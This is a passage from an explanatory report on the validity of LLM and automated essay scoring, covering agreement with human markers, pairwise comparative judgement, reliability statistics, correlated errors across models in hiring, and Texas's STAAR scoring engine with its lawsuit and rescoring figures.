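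The researchers also tested the models on 55 scripts, each made up of five essays of about 300 words. With no guidance, the models marked the scripts about 14 points lower than the human markers did, on average. Giving the models five example scripts with their marks cut their combined average error from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the 6.8 by which two human markers typically differed. But the rank correlation with the human marks was only .03, so the models had learned roughly what marks people give, but not which essays were better. A program that gave every script 66 would probably have had an even smaller error, a little over 2 marks, because the average of five markers who rarely agree varies little from script to script.

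The human markers did not agree on the order of the essays either. The rank correlation between markers averaged .05, and the reliability of a single marker was about .04. With marks this noisy, even an error-free judge would be expected to correlate at only about .4 with the five markers' average. The Durham essays are therefore poor evidence that models can't judge essays, though they do show that a small average error can be worthless as a sign of good judgment.

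Yeadon and colleagues' results are relevant to the concern that language-model judges favour AI-written text. Human markers gave AI-written and student-written essays almost the same average mark, but the models gave the AI-written essays lower marks under nearly all conditions. The study did not test whether a judge favours essays written by its own model.

The models performed best on 1,400 plots from a laboratory course. Three models that accept images scored them with rank correlations of .84 to .91. Gemini's average error was 4.2 marks out of 70, within the range of differences between human markers (2.4 to 5.2). The models also received the code leading up to each plot, but the human markers did not. A good plot has visible features, such as labelled axes and sensible units, which are easier to agree on than the quality of an argument.

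Whether disagreement between models helps identify scoring errors also depends on the kind of task. For the school and textbook questions, having people review the 20% of answers on which the models differed most would catch 59% of the total error. For the essays, this method would catch less error than reviewing essays chosen at random.

### Seven marks for each essay

An overall mark can look reasonable even when the judgements behind it are wrong. For *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from Cardiff University. The models marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers used the original assignment's weights to combine these into an overall mark.

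The overall marks given by humans averaged 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from about 4 marks lower to 7 higher, depending on the model and prompt. The gaps were wider on single criteria. In one setting, ChatGPT-4o's average for content was 16 marks above the human average, and in another its average for presentation was 8 below. On individual essays, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. A student who used the criterion marks to decide what to revise could easily choose the wrong part of the essay to work on.

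The researchers tried four ways of prompting. Pasting all the essays into one chat, as a busy lecturer might, generally produced the highest marks and the narrowest spread. Showing the model human marks for some essays, with or without the written feedback, led to small, inconsistent gains. When the model marked the same essay repeatedly, its overall scores were fairly stable, typically with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 marks.

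The models compressed the range of marks more than in OpRaise. An essay that a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from a model, and one marked at 80 would get about 67. Kay and colleagues suggest that the models may still broadly recognise better and weaker essays, but a one-mark difference is weak evidence of that. Only one academic marked each essay, so human error must explain part of the result. It could explain all of it only if the Cardiff marks were almost as noisy as those on Durham's short essays.

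### Choosing the better of two essays

More favourable evidence comes from schools in England, where the company No More Marking uses LLM judges to compare pieces of writing instead of marking them one by one. In this method, called comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The method goes back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

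Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports an early trial with 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12, in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the previous assessment of that year group, human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions in an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14. Half of the disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 were over pieces more than 80 points apart.

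These are good results on a very large sample, but the company is reporting on its own product. Its staff, apparently without independent reviewers, judged that all the really big disagreements were human errors, such as marking down a good piece in bad handwriting. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports lower agreement, 77%, in a history trial.

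Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, offer further evidence in the company's favour. Pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about as strongly under AI judges as under human ones, and AI scores rose with age along the curve that earlier research predicts. A judge that favoured length could also produce both findings, since older children generally write more and pupils who write a lot tend to keep doing so. Christodoulou has also looked for ways to game the judges and found no systematic one. ETS tested e-rater more rigorously by inviting outsiders to try to game it.

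Comparing pairs avoids some of the difficulties of absolute marking. A judge that gives an essay 62 needs to know what 62 means at that university. Suppose three essays deserve 50, 63 and 75, and a judge marks them 58, 61 and 65. It has compressed a range of 25 marks to 7 and put the best essay in the wrong band. If it compared them in pairs, it could still choose the right winner every time. The scale would then come from the pattern of wins, often through the Bradley–Terry model:

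probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two essays' positions on the scale. If A wins three times out of four, it lies 1.1 units above B. Each essay also takes part in many comparisons, so one odd decision distorts its score less. The exam board AQA stresses this advantage for human judges in its *Comparative Judgement*.

There is little direct evidence that models judge better when they compare pairs. No More Marking says that it first asked a model for marks and got "baffling errors", but gives no figures. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) mentions an experiment by Raina and Gales on a different task, ranking reading questions by difficulty. ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of .40 with the true order, while its absolute ratings had a correlation of only .18.

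The psychology marks give a rough idea of how much pairing would have to improve agreement between the models and the human markers. If the marks follow a bell curve, the rank correlations in OpRaise imply that the two would prefer the same essay in about 75% of random pairs at Cambridge, 67% at Nottingham and 63% at Manchester Metropolitan. We can't credit the whole difference between these figures and No More Marking's 83% to its method, because schoolchildren probably differ more in their writing than psychology undergraduates do, which makes it easier to choose between two essays.

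Comparing essays in pairs also doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always prefers the longer essay, more comparisons will only make the ranking by length more precise. Norman and colleagues found that other judges were influenced by which essay came first, but that effect is easier to deal with because each pair can be run in both orders.

A ranking also doesn't show who should pass. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* suggests including scripts at the grade boundaries. The history department would then have to find essays that deserve exactly 60, and if it chose them badly, the boundary would be wrong for every student.

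## Why a consistent judge can still misclassify people

Suppose a history department's LLM judge scores the same essay twice and gives it 62 both times. It gives 62 again after a lecturer rewords the prompt, and so does a model from a different company. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the essay deserves 62, or even that the student belongs above the department's cutoff of 60. Both models may be giving her several extra marks for fluent prose.

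Reports on LLM judges often treat such checks as one test of "consistency", but they answer different questions:

| Question | How to test it | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat its score? | Run the same model and prompt on the same work again | The judge may repeat an error |
| Do different judges agree? | Have several models score the same work | The models may share an error |
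| Does the score survive a change of wording? | Paraphrase the prompt without changing its meaning | The error may occur under every wording |
| Are the decisions correct? | Compare each pass or fail with a trusted verdict | The trusted verdict may be wrong |

### Stable scores, wrong decisions

In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) tested everything in the table except wording. They had versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score 996 students' short science answers, three times each, on five criteria. An average of at least 3 out of 4 counted as a pass. According to the dataset's official labels, about 250 of the answers were correct.

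| Model | Consistency between runs (intraclass correlation) | Correct decisions | Correct answers failed | Incorrect answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | .935 | 84.5% | 77 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | .977 | 84.0% | 73 | 86 |
| Qianwen | .945 | 83.0% | 125 | 44 |

The models' scores also agreed closely, with correlations of about .90. Yet a program that marked every answer incorrect would have been right 75% of the time. Qianwen was slightly more consistent than GPT when scoring the same answers again, but it marked half of the correct answers incorrect.

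Qianwen's scores still contained useful information. A pass mark of 2.5 would have failed only about 53 correct answers, but it would have passed about 148 incorrect ones. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, because partly correct answers were labeled incorrect and a teacher might have passed some of them.

Consistency and accuracy can go together. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* tested models on medical students' answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .93 with itself and .88 to .90 with the majority verdict of the human markers, while pairs of human markers reached .90 to .92. Models agreed much less with people in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, where both rated AI answers about global health. Average kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was .90 between runs of the same model, .53 between models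 and .22 between models and people. The people agreed with one another at only .32, so their ratings were a poor standard for accuracy.

Repeat runs with the same prompt also don't show how much the scores depend on that prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same marks whenever it re-marked the psychology assignments, but Corsi and colleagues found that its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across their 27 prompts. GPT's error ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The prompts differed in content as well as wording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a narrower test with GPT-4o mini, an older model, in which the researchers reordered or paraphrased a rubric without changing its meaning. Scores shifted most when the method relied directly on the rubric's text. They were fairly stable when the method first turned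 the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

### A statistic that describes the answers

Trusted verdicts are expensive, so a department may prefer a statistic it can calculate from a single run of the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three such statistics and shows that none isolates the judge's accuracy.

Zhu created 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, the claims a full answer would make. Each answer contained a random selection of these elements, often with a related but different statement in place of a missing one, so Zhu knew the right verdict on every element in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked each element as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the elements.

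One of the statistics, KR-20, measures internal consistency. It is high when answers that contain one element tend to contain the others:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores)

K is the number of elements, and p is the share of answers marked as containing a given element. The sum is the variance the totals would have if the elements were unrelated. For the error-free verdicts, the sum was about 2.47 and the actual variance of the totals was about 4.67, so KR-20 was 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about .52.

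KR-20 was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the error-free ones. A department that took .52 as the judge's reliability might reject the judge as mediocre, although a perfect judge would have scored .523. The coefficient was low because Zhu had chosen the elements in each answer at random, so they were largely unrelated.

When Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% in simulations and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68. A judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of .451 on one set of answers, and a judge with twice that error rate had a KR-20 of .457 on a more varied set. A department that tested its judge on students of similar ability could get a low KR-20 even with a good judge.

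The close match between .522 and .523 was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have reduced the coefficient to about .47, but the judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which brought it back up. Some patterns of error can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

Variation in the students' work can also affect measures of agreement between models. Corsi and colleagues found that measured agreement was highest at Manchester Metropolitan (an intraclass correlation of .92), where the models were least accurate, and lowest at Nottingham (.85). Human marks also varied most at Manchester Metropolitan and least at Nottingham. If the models' marks did too, that could explain part of the difference in agreement, because the same disagreement in marks gives a higher correlation when the work varies more.

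### Two statistics that look like accuracy

The other statistics that Zhu examined, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, take the pass mark into account. Both usually lie between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake them for the share of correct decisions. Zhu compared them with the judge's actual accuracy:

| Elements needed to pass | Judge's correct decisions | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: error-free | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: error-free |
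|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .961 | .741 | .676 | .882 | .846 |
| 5 | .928 | .600 | .543 | .812 | .781 |
| 6 | .900 | .516 | .541 | .759 | .750 |
| 7 | .917 | .608 | .673 | .750 | .769 |

An error-free scorer makes 100% correct decisions, so a measure of accuracy should give it a 1. Neither statistic does.

The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark:

dependability index = mean of (long-run score − pass mark)² ÷ mean of (observed score − pass mark)²

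The long-run score is the share of elements that a student would get right over endless checklists on the topic. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6, and half of the students have a long-run score of 0.7 and half 0.5. The top of the ratio is then 0.01. With ten elements on the checklist, chance variation in which elements appear adds about 0.023 to the bottom, so even if the judge marks every element perfectly, the index is 0.01 ÷ 0.033, or about .30. The index depends on how far each score is from the pass mark, whereas a decision is correct as long as it puts the student on the right side of it.

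Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates the share of decisions that are correct, but it compares them with the student's long-run score. Suppose a student knows 65% of the material but happens to get a ten-element checklist on which she knows only five. A perfect judge gives her 5, and she fails if the pass mark is 6. Under Livingston–Lewis, this counts as a wrong decision because she would pass on most other checklists.

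This is useful for the generalisation step of Kane's argument, since the choice of questions put the student at a disadvantage. A longer checklist might help her, but a better judge would not.

A department without trusted verdicts can still check its judge's consistency by varying the prompt's wording. Zhu simulated a judge that always gave an answer the same score under one wording but often gave it a different score under another. Repeat runs with one wording would make this judge look perfectly reliable. Scoring the same answers under three wordings revealed the problem on average, but single studies were imprecise, with reliability estimates ranging from .67 to .99 in the middle 90% of simulations. Even a precise estimate would show only how much the wording affects the scores, not which wording gives the right ones.

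### Errors at the pass mark

With a pass mark of six elements, Zhu's judge made the right decision on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90%. At that rate, about 100 of 1,000 candidates would get the wrong result (95% confidence interval: 55 to 149).

A wrong result either passes someone who should fail (a false accept) or fails someone who should pass (a false reject). The judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones, a single error in about 990, so at least 17 of its 18 wrong decisions must have been false accepts. Of the 100 misclassified candidates, at least 94 would pass when they should fail.

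The risk is greatest just below the pass mark. If the judge's errors were independent, a candidate with five elements would have a 42% chance of passing by getting undeserved credit for at least one more. With four elements, the chance would be 12%. The department could raise the pass mark to seven to offset this leniency, but then about 64% of candidates who deserved exactly six would fail, because the judge would not have given them any undeserved credit. The department would do better to find out which elements cause the errors. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

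The balance between false accepts and false rejects matters because they harm different people. In a nursing exam, a false accept can harm patients, and a false reject can deny a competent nurse a career. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a judge that makes 100 false accepts from one that makes 100 false rejects.

Accuracy also depends on the candidates. If nearly all of them deserved credit for nine or ten elements, the same lenient judge would hardly ever misclassify anyone at a pass mark of six. A department can therefore learn little from a vendor's figure of 90% unless its students are distributed around the pass mark much like the candidates the vendor tested.

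How a system treats unusable output can change the balance of errors. If the system had failed the 30 answers for which Zhu's judge returned no usable verdict, accuracy over all 210 answers would have fallen to 85.2%. That implies 13 more wrong decisions, all false rejects. At that rate, about 60 of every 1,000 candidates would wrongly fail because of a technical fault.

These figures illustrate the method but do not predict results on real exams. Zhu tested one small model on constructed answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which made the task easier than judging students' own phrasing. A stronger model might do better on the same answers.

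### When institutions share the same errors

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same judge in the same way, the chance can be one in ten.

Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply to all five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 50,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but most of them are rejected only once and can still get a job elsewhere. If the employers share a judge, the same 10,000 people are rejected by all five. An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

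Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan discuss the danger of "monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the idea to systems that share only some components, such as training data. Screening products from different vendors could therefore share errors if they were built on the same language model.

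Different language models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong have one especially tempting wrong answer.

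*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of .391 among nine LLM judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. If the errors of the five employers' judges were this correlated, then under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) all five would reject about one qualified person in 70. Correlations may be quite different in hiring, but the result shows that using different models may reduce the risk much less than employers expect.

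A majority vote doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

### Shared errors in hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. Some of the 20% were probably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were wrongly excluded.

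*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) offers clearer evidence of a shared error. The researchers had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually chose the other person. The models' base versions, which had only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6% of applicants. After further training, the models excluded 17.3%. Much of the increase probably came from better agreement about skills and experience. But the researchers also varied the names and graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles, and the trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Differences in skills or experience can't explain that gap.

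Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Its classifiers, an older kind of algorithm than language models, scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

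For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Universal rejection was about as common there as it would be if the companies' decisions were independent. The two datasets differ in their jobs, countries and applicants, so the vendor's algorithms may not explain the whole contrast. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

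### Does a shared judge leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not employers share an algorithm. If they do share one, the first employer hires the top-ranked person, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. The authors accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes the number of jobs can vary.

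Kim and colleagues simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs and found some benefits when employers shared a model. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired when employers shared a model, and about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A shared model therefore reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely.

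A shared error can determine which people go without jobs, even if the number of people without jobs stays the same. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that it is unfair to exclude the same people everywhere, even if overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would change its ranking as people gained experience or qualifications. This applies less to someone the judge marks down for unidiomatic phrasing, because another year of good work might not change how she writes.

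Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that independent judgements bring in more information. If one employer's algorithm rejects a good applicant, another's may accept her. But a shared algorithm can be better if it is much more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones.

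The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to most exams. A university can usually pass everyone who reaches the pass mark, so failing one student doesn't open a place for another. If several universities use the same judge and the same pass mark, a student whose work the judge underrates can fail at all of them.

Appealing to a second model may not protect someone who has been misclassified, because different models can make the same mistakes. All three of Zhao and Li's models were wrong on the same 89 of the 996 answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 12, given how often each model failed correct answers and passed incorrect ones.

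## How scores come to carry decisions they were not validated for

Suppose the history department has tested its LLM judge only for commenting on drafts. In May a lecturer falls ill with 90 final essays unmarked, and the judge's scores for them are already in a spreadsheet. A colleague takes a minute to copy them into the column for final marks, though gathering evidence that they are valid for that purpose could take a year. This is a change of use, which means using a score for a purpose for which nobody has shown it to be valid, or changing the scorer while the purpose stays the same.

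Kane's chain runs from scoring through generalisation and extrapolation to a decision. Different changes of use remove the support from different steps:

| Change | What the earlier evidence supported | Step that loses its support |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a draft becomes a grade | The comments help students revise | Scoring and generalisation: the number reflects the work, and another run or essay would give much the same |
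| A flag for closer reading becomes a rejection | Flagged cases deserve a second look | Decision: everyone with a flag should get the same outcome |
| Pupils' scores become a school's rating | Each score reflects what a pupil can do | Extrapolation: the scores also reflect how good the school is |
| A new scorer replaces the old one | The old scorer's marks were sound | Scoring, and every later step that depends on it |

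Using the judge's feedback scores as grades can also invalidate earlier evidence that it agrees with historians, because students who revised their drafts until its score stopped rising have practised on the same judge that now grades them.

A flag that helps people choose which cases to read can do harm if they act on it without reading the cases. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a university and 100 of them are unsuitable. A judge flags 90 of the unsuitable applicants and 180 of the 900 suitable ones. Tutors who read only the flagged files closely have 270 to read instead of 1,000, and they overlook ten unsuitable applicants. But if the admissions office gets busy and rejects flagged applicants without reading their files, it turns away 180 suitable people, two-thirds of everyone it rejects, even though the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

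### One pupil or four hundred

When pupils' scores become a school's rating, the errors that matter change too. Suppose a scoring engine's errors on individual essays are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If they are also independent of one another, the error in a school's mean is smaller:

random error in the mean = random error in one score ÷ √number of pupils

For 400 pupils, this gives 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 points. Now suppose the engine also scores every essay 0.2 points too low. Averaging does not reduce this bias, because all the errors are in the same direction.

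| Pupils averaged | Random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For one pupil, the random error matters more than the bias. If she deserves a score one point above the pass mark, random error alone gives her a 16% chance of failing, and the bias raises this to 21%. In the school's average, the bias is four times the random error. A study showing that the engine gets school averages right therefore doesn't justify using it to fail a pupil, and a study showing that it scores individual pupils reasonably well may miss a bias large enough to change a school's rating.

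The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares a scoring engine with human readers on essays from the state's tests. On the score for ideas, which runs from 0 to 6, the two matched exactly on only 49 to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level, and differed by two points or more on 7 to 13%. Yet the engine's average was never more than 0.12 points from the human average.

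Much of this disagreement comes from differences between human readers. Each reader scored ideas from 0 to 3, and two readers gave the same score to 60 to 69% of essays. The engine combines two models, and each model matched a reader about as often as a second reader did, or slightly more often. A pupil's score would therefore have depended partly on luck with human readers as well.

A correct average for the state can hide errors for schools, just as it can for groups of students. The engine might, for example, give 0.3 points too much to essays written to a formula that only some schools teach, and 0.3 too little to the rest. The agency checked the engine by question and by student group, but not by school. Its random check covered about 10% of responses, or around ten essays from a school with 100 pupils in the grade. If the engine and the readers typically differ by about a point on an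 essay, their average difference over ten essays is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so the check could easily miss a bias of that size in one school.

### Language tests for university entry and residence

A language test can gain new uses without changing. A university, an employer and an immigration authority can each apply their own minimum to the same score. University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* points out that language proficiency can determine whether someone may study, work or live in another country. Several organisations that run standardised language tests already use automated scoring.

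Suppose a testing company shows that its scores predict how well students write in their first year at university. This supports extrapolating from the test to university essays. An immigration authority that uses the same scores may want to know whether an applicant can deal with a letter from a landlord or a child's school, and it needs separate evidence for that. It also needs a separate argument for its decision, because the reasons for keeping someone off a degree course until her English improves have little bearing on whether to refuse her a residence permit.

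The engine may also be less precise at the new pass mark. Suppose the company trained it mostly on essays by university applicants, and the random error in its scores has a standard deviation of 3 points near the university's pass mark but 8 points near the lower pass mark for residence. A candidate who deserves a score 5 points above the pass mark would have a 5% chance of failing when applying to the university and a 27% chance when applying for residence. A rejected student can perhaps retake the test in time for the next intake, but someone whose permit is about to expire may not get another attempt.

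Muñoz Sánchez's doctoral thesis, *Fairness in the Age of Automation*, defended in Gothenburg in November 2026, examined models that assign learners' texts to levels on the Common European Framework of Reference, a widely used scale of language proficiency. Most of the texts were in Swedish, with some in English and French, and some of the models were based on BERT. The models appeared to rely on relevant features of learners' language, but their performance was much lower than Muñoz Sánchez considers acceptable for any high-stakes use.

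Commercial engines may well do better than these research models. In *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system*, Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) report that their company's engine behaved stably and in line with the construct under operating conditions. They say that this first phase is not a definitive validation and leave precision and fairness to later phases, though a decision about residence depends heavily on both.

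### Texas replaces most of its human scorers

Texas tests pupils from third grade to high school with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points. The redesigned test has six to seven times as many written answers as before, and people scored all of them in spring 2023. That December the state education agency introduced an automated scoring engine, saying that human scoring would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The scores still count towards school ratings, and passing is still a common way for high school students to meet one of the graduation requirements.

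According to The Texas Tribune, the agency built the system from about 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds. The engine, run by Cambium, learns to predict human scores from measures of meaning and of writing quality, such as grammar and sentence variety. It is not a prompted language model. The agency objects to calling it AI, but Walter Stroup, an education professor quoted by The Austin Chronicle, replies that it is still machine learning. Whether it is called AI matters less for validity than the fact that it is trained to predict human scores.

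The engine scores every response written in English. In *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the Texas Education Agency promises that at least 25% will then go to people, whose score becomes final. In spring 2024, 28% of 9.7 million responses did. Only about 10% went to people at random, and the rest went because the engine's confidence score was low or the response was flagged as unusual. Checking a random sample can reveal a fault that affects many pupils, but it doesn't by itself correct the score of a pupil whose essay isn't in the sample.

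Some flags gave an essay a zero without any human reading it. The engine gave a zero to any essay of eight words or fewer, and to any essay in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage or the instructions. These and similar rules accounted for about 10% of the 3.2 million essays. Other flags sent the essay to an expert, whose score can be compared with an automatic zero. When the engine flagged unfamiliar vocabulary, experts gave 97 to 100% of the essays a zero for ideas, so automatic zeros would change little. When it flagged an unusual score in third grade, experts gave a zero to only 8%, so automatic zeros would contradict the experts on the other 92%.

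Cambium also changed the scorer after the spring 2024 test closed, retraining every model on human-scored responses from that test and scoring everything again. This is sensible, because pupils may write differently in a real test than in a trial, but evidence about the original models doesn't cover the ones that produced the final scores. Cambium tested the new models on the full random sample, and they met the agency's criteria on every question.

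### The rise in zeros

Zeros on written answers rose across the state when the engine debuted in December 2023. The agency gave two explanations. The first was that the new rubric allowed a zero for an answer without coherent structure or evidence, whereas in December 2022 a student could get a zero only by giving no answer. The second was that most students who take the December test are retaking it after a low score.

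The new rubric could explain a rise in zeros since the previous December, and students retaking the test could explain why December's scores were lower than the spring's. Retakers can't explain the "drastic increase" in zeros that the superintendent of Lewisville's schools reported, because some high school students there take the test for the first time in December. The new rubric might explain it, but the scorer had also changed since the previous December, so comparing the two years can't separate the effects of the two changes.

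To separate them, people have to score the same responses as the engine. Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) describes such a comparison on responses from spring 2023, in which the engine matched human scores at least as often as human scorers matched one another. The random sample from spring 2024 is stronger evidence because the engine's scores counted on that test. The engine's average score for ideas was slightly higher than the human average in seven of the eight grades, so the engine evidently did not cause a general fall in essay scores that spring.

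However, this comparison left out every response the engine flagged, including those it automatically scored zero. It therefore can't show whether people would have given the same zeros.

### The lawsuit over school ratings

Texas uses STAAR results to give every school and district a grade from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the state's education commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board. More than 120 districts sued over the 2023 ratings, mainly because of stricter standards for college and career readiness (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

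In August 2024 five districts sued to stop the next set of ratings, and 28 more joined them. In their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024), the plaintiff school districts accused the commissioner of introducing computer scoring without making sure the scores remained valid and reliable. A county court blocked the ratings.

In July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals lifted the block and dismissed the claims (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*). State law requires an independent body to find the test valid and reliable, and the court held that the state's advisory committee of testing experts had done so. Committee members defended automated scoring in detail, and one of them, the Harvard professor Andrew Ho, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The districts' witnesses were experienced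 educators who found some results inexplicable, but none was an expert in testing. The court ruled that their doubts were not evidence that the scores were invalid.

The court ruled that Texas could lawfully publish the ratings. It said it could judge only whether the system was legal, not whether it was "wise or fair", and it did not decide whether engine scores are accurate enough to separate a C school from a B school. The districts had asked for data on rescoring and on scores by school, which might have helped them find bias. The majority thought the request far too broad, though a dissenting judge would have allowed a targeted search for evidence.

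### Why 35% is not an error rate

Districts can also ask for a person to rescore an answer. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35% received higher scores. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

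The 35% figure is not the engine's error rate. Dallas didn't choose the tests at random. The state charges $50 for each test whose score stays the same, so a district has good reason to submit tests whose scores it expects to rise. Some of the original scores may also have come from people. And rescoring can raise a score but never lower it, so ordinary disagreement between two scorers appears only as higher scores.

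Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 10, and every scorer, human or machine, gives it a 4 a quarter of the time, a 5 half of the time and a 6 a quarter of the time. If a district submits such essays for rescoring at random, the second score will be higher for 31% and lower for another 31%, but pupils whose second score is lower keep their first. If the district submits only the essays that got a 4, 75% will rise. So 35% of rescored essays could rise even if the engine is exactly as accurate as the people who check it.

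The rule against lowering scores also creates a bias. In this example, rescoring randomly chosen essays raises their average by 0.375 points, although the writing is the same. A district that had every essay rescored would keep that gain however many pupils it had, while schools in districts that didn't ask would get no benefit. At $50 for each unchanged score, Dallas would have paid about $176,000. The Austin Chronicle reports that after Arlington's district had its tests rescored, 38 of its schools got higher scores and some rose from an F to a D.

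Dallas's third-grade results are harder to explain by chance. Scores rose on about 85% of roughly 450 tests, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Automatic zeros are one possible cause, because an essay that wrongly got one could easily gain four points, and in 2024 third graders got more of them than any other grade (about 16% of essays). But this is a guess, and teachers may have been good at spotting the worst errors.

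More recent figures support the view that districts send their strongest cases first. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. The number of raised scores only about doubled from 2025, to just over 13,300, so the success rate fell from about 28% to 21%.

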